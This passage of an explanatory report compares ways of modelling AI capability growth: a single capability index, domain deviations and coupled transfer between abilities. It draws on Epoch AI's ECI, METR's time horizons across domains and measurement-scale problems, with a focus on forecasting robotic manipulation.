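| One capability index | One number per system determines its expected score on every benchmark | Many systems that took overlapping sets of benchmarks | All scores rise when the index rises |
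| Index plus domain deviations | A system can be better or worse in a domain than its index implies | The same, with several benchmarks per domain | Domains rise together, with some systems ahead or behind in each |
| Coupled growth | Training on one ability changes the others | A transfer ratio for every pair, and the amount of training on each ability | Growth depends on what developers train on |

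The coupled model uses a transfer matrix, which is a table of the transfer ratios from each ability to every other. In its simplest form, the gain on ability B over a short period is:

gain on B = r × (e_B + Σ T_A→B · e_A), summed over every other ability A

Here e_A is the amount of training on ability A, T_A→B is the transfer ratio from A to B, and r is the gain on B from one unit of training on B.

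Suppose developers put 80 units of training into language, 15 into planning and 5 into manipulation. If the transfer ratio to manipulation is 0.02 from language and 0.05 from planning, manipulation gets the equivalent of 5 + 1.6 + 0.75 = 7.35 units. Almost a third of its growth comes from training in the other two abilities, even though both ratios are small. Doubling the language training would make manipulation improve 22% faster, while doubling the manipulation training would make it improve 68% faster.

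The formula adds the gains together, which is often wrong. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit of training on another domain disappeared once the model also trained on the target domain, and the order of training mattered. For six abilities, the formula also needs 30 transfer ratios, which can't be estimated from past trends because developers have been improving many abilities at the same time.

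### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a working example of the single-index model. It uses the framework of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. The formula is:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

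C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

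Epoch AI starts with only the scores, so it estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. The current version is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each model as well as a best estimate. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes are weak evidence of how capable a model is. It does not use release dates or computing power, so any upward trend comes from the scores.

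Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the units are arbitrary. In September 2026 its Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared.

At that rate, the best models would take about eleven months to go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, and two and a half years on one with WeirdML's slope. A single underlying capability could therefore produce different rates of progress on two benchmarks.

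### What domain scores can show

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show how far a model's ability in each domain differs from its general ECI score. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics index keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using mathematics scores alone. GPT-6 Astra has a mathematics index of 170, so it does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 170. In software engineering it scores 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

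These indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at other things. Suppose mathematical ability rises by two points whenever general capability rises by one, and a mathematics benchmark has a slope of 0.1 with respect to mathematical ability. Its slope with respect to general capability is then 0.2, and fitting the general index will give this second slope. A mathematics index calculated with it will rise exactly as fast as the general index, because the steeper slope already accounts for the extra growth in mathematical ability.

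Epoch AI warns about this and recommends using the domain indices only to detect sudden jumps or changes in one family of models relative to others. This limitation is serious for a lagging ability, because an index of manipulation built the same way would rise at the general pace even if robots were falling further behind.

The general index contained almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 and estimated everything again to produce the cybersecurity index. A manipulation index would need a similar addition, along with enough systems evaluated on both robot tests and text tests.

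### An index with four axes

A single index works especially poorly when it includes people. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, added groups of people to the scale as if they were AI models. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people ranked above experts. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but used to be hard for AI, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. Removing 8 of the benchmarks restored a sensible order. Missing data also contributed to the problem, since most of the expert groups moved back above average people when the researchers filled in estimated scores for the easy tests.

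In 2026 the lab extended the method to four abilities. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the expected score depends on the weighted sum, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend most heavily on each:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
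| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, visual physics puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, FrontierMath | Above every group of people |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks, freelance work | About level with educated non-specialists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as BoolQ | Unknown, because the newest models have not taken them |

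The lab forecasts that the best models will match experts on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028. These dates are fragile. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six for each model or group of people. With so little data, repeated runs of the analysis found different axes until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence. The forecasts also predate GPT-6 Astra.

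The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did. But the data includes people, whose strengths differ from those of AI models much more than the models' strengths differ from each other, so the result is weaker evidence for separate abilities in AI than it seems. The fourth axis may reflect the age of the tests more than any ability. None of the axes corresponds to manipulation or social cognition.

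The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once. This is closer to the weak-link rule, but the calculation did not converge. The available scores are apparently too sparse to determine which combination rule is right.

### Growth rates in different domains

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. METR's formula has the same form as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the capability and the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty.

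METR first measured this on software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended it to nine existing benchmarks:

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Based on driving time between human interventions | About 20 months |

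The time horizon for computer use was about 50 times shorter than for software but growing at a similar rate. A factor of 50 is about 5.6 doublings, which at four months each is a lag of just under two years. If the rates stayed the same, computer use would reach any given time horizon about two years after software, and the factor of 50 would never shrink. Driving would fall further behind, because its time horizon doubles every 20 months while software's doubles every 4. Software's time horizon would therefore grow relative to driving's by a factor of about 5 every year.

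The estimates are noisy. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR had to assume how much harder longer tasks are for the models. It also estimated how long tasks take people where that data was missing. The times for one set of competition problems came partly from the researcher's memory of practising for job interviews.

Time horizons don't suit every ability. On questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for those lasting 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. That length would be a misleading time horizon for perception, because a question about a long video can be easy.

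Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the lag in computer use. METR cites an analysis of 550 failures on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. More than 75% of the failures involved inaccurate clicks, often after the model had planned correctly. If clicking was the main problem, fixing it could have let computer use catch up quickly. But models also had short time horizons on WebArena, where they can read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at an image, so clicking can't be the whole explanation.

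METR had too few domains with short time horizons to know whether such domains tend to catch up or stagnate. It collected data on 18 simulated robot tasks from the RLBench benchmark, using the length of demonstrations as the time a human would take. It still wanted success rates for individual tasks to check whether longer tasks were harder for robots.

As of May 2026, updates to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had added newer models but no new domains. METR still expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Its software tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, which makes it harder to tell how far other domains lag behind software.

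### How the combination rule changes the apparent pace

Growth rates for separate abilities don't determine how fast AI is improving overall. Suppose ability A rises from 0.6 to 0.9 in one year while ability B rises from 0.3 to 0.35. In the following year, A rises only to 0.95, while B rises to 0.65:

| Combination rule | Start | After year 1 | After year 2 | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 2 |
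|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.45 | 0.625 | 0.80 | 39% | 28% |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.315 | 0.618 | 75% | 96% |
| Weaker ability | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 17% | 86% |

In the first year, progress looks fastest when measured by the product and slowest when measured by the weaker ability. In the second year, progress appears to slow under the average but speed up under the other two rules. A forecaster who tracks only the average could miss the year in which tasks that need both abilities become practical.

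METR points out that when and how fast automation happens will probably depend on the last skills that AI acquires, so measuring the skills that improve slowly is especially important.

### Whether capability has a unit

Describing progress as fast or slow assumes that equal steps on a scale represent equal increases in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4.

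In the ECI, the logistic curve determines the size of a step. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores equally well and give different distances. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150, although other things people care about may not rise in proportion. Lewis compares this to asking whether the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is as large as the step from 130 to 145. The scoring method makes those two steps equal, so their equality is not evidence that the differences in intelligence are equal.

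Time horizons have the same problem, although minutes are a real unit. The time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Lewis observes that if capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The increase is only 1.3 doublings. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so the same progress can appear as a straight line in ECI points and a steep curve in minutes.

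The objection can affect extrapolations from these scales, but not the choice of the best model, because a change of scale that preserves the order of the models can't change which one is best. Suppose an index is 10 one year and 20 the next. A straight line gives 30 for the year after. If the index is squared, the values are 100 and 400, and a straight line gives 700, which is only about 26 on the original index. Both scales rank every model in the same order, so the ranking can't show which forecast is better.

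Comparisons between abilities also depend on the scale. In the first year of the example, ability A improved six times as much as B in percentage points, three times as much in percentage growth, and about eight times as much on the logistic scale that the ECI uses.

Transfer ratios are somewhat less sensitive to the choice of scale. If training on another ability raises a score from 50% to 60%, and direct training raises it from 50% to 90%, the ratio is 0.25 in percentage points and 0.18 on the logistic scale. But as long as both gains start from the same score, an order-preserving change of scale cannot alter whether transfer is positive or negative, or which kind of training helps more.

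### An index follows the benchmarks that exist

Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the benchmarks change as the models do. Lewis argues that this change in benchmarks could have produced the apparent acceleration of AI in 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about that time, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning, areas that suit these models. Adding such benchmarks shifts the measure of "general capability" towards what the newest models do best.

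In April 2026 Epoch AI reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The exception was WeirdML, a single benchmark rather than a changing collection. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which fits his explanation. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, and WeirdML might be an exception because reasoning models helped less on its tasks. Giving old and new models the same fixed set of tests would help decide between the two explanations.

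The index's omissions are the bigger problem for modelling the six abilities. If it contains no robot tests, it can keep rising while manipulation does not improve. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in their own domain, and this could easily happen to a system built to control robots.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking important milestones, or data on how people use AI and what it is worth to them, instead of reducing everything to one number. For manipulation, a milestone such as unloading a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen would be easy to interpret and would need no assumption about units. But a list of milestones gives little warning before a system reaches the next one.

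### Transfer in larger models

Another weakness of the coupled model is that most of its transfer ratios for reasoning come from fairly small AI models and may change as models grow.

Transfer ratios measured in small models could fall in large commercial models, which have already made the easy gains that a small model gets from almost any training. The ratios could also rise, since the benefit of learning speech and text together was greater in Aghajanyan and colleagues' larger networks. Small-model ratios should therefore not all be multiplied by the same factor. Repeating one transfer experiment at several model sizes, with the same data and tests, would show whether its ratio follows a trend that can be extrapolated. Until then, a forecast based on a transfer matrix should use a wide range for each entry.

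### What the models predict for manipulation

The four models disagree about how an ability that lags behind, such as manipulation, will develop:

| Model | Prediction for manipulation | If language improves but robot training does not |
|---|---|---|
| Separate trends | Continues at its own rate | No effect |
| One capability index | Rises with general capability, once the index includes robot tests | Manipulation improves too |
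| Index plus domain deviations | Rises with general capability but stays behind, unless its deviation changes | Manipulation improves, though the gap may remain |
| Coupled growth | Depends on robot training and on transfer from other abilities | Improves by an amount that depends on the transfer ratio |

If language and manipulation both improve at constant rates, a model with a separate trend for each ability will fit the data, and so will a single index that gives the manipulation benchmark a shallower slope. Researchers can tell the two models apart only from periods when one ability speeds up or slows down.

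Researchers could directly test whether abilities follow separate trends or a single index by replacing the vision-language model in a robot with a newer one and keeping the robot training data the same. A large improvement in manipulation would be evidence against separate trends. Zhang and colleagues found that better vision-language models were not reliably better at controlling robots. This is only weak evidence against a single index, because their manipulation benchmarks gave conflicting results.

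A sudden increase in robot data would also test the models. If manipulation improved sharply while language continued at its previous pace, a single index would have trouble accounting for the difference. An index with deviations could record the jump afterwards but would not have predicted it. The coupled model could have predicted it from the amount of new training if the researchers had estimated its ratios beforehand. Better grippers could also cause a jump, so Brundage's separate variable for robot hardware is worth keeping.

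Forecasters could also compare the models on past data by fitting each one to scores up to the end of 2025 and using it to predict the 2026 scores, much as Zhu predicted one hidden benchmark from the others. The coupled model could fit the earlier scores well simply because it has 30 adjustable transfer ratios, so it should also have to predict the later scores better than separate trends do. Text benchmarks probably provide enough data to start now. For manipulation, researchers would first need several years of results from the same tasks on comparable robots.
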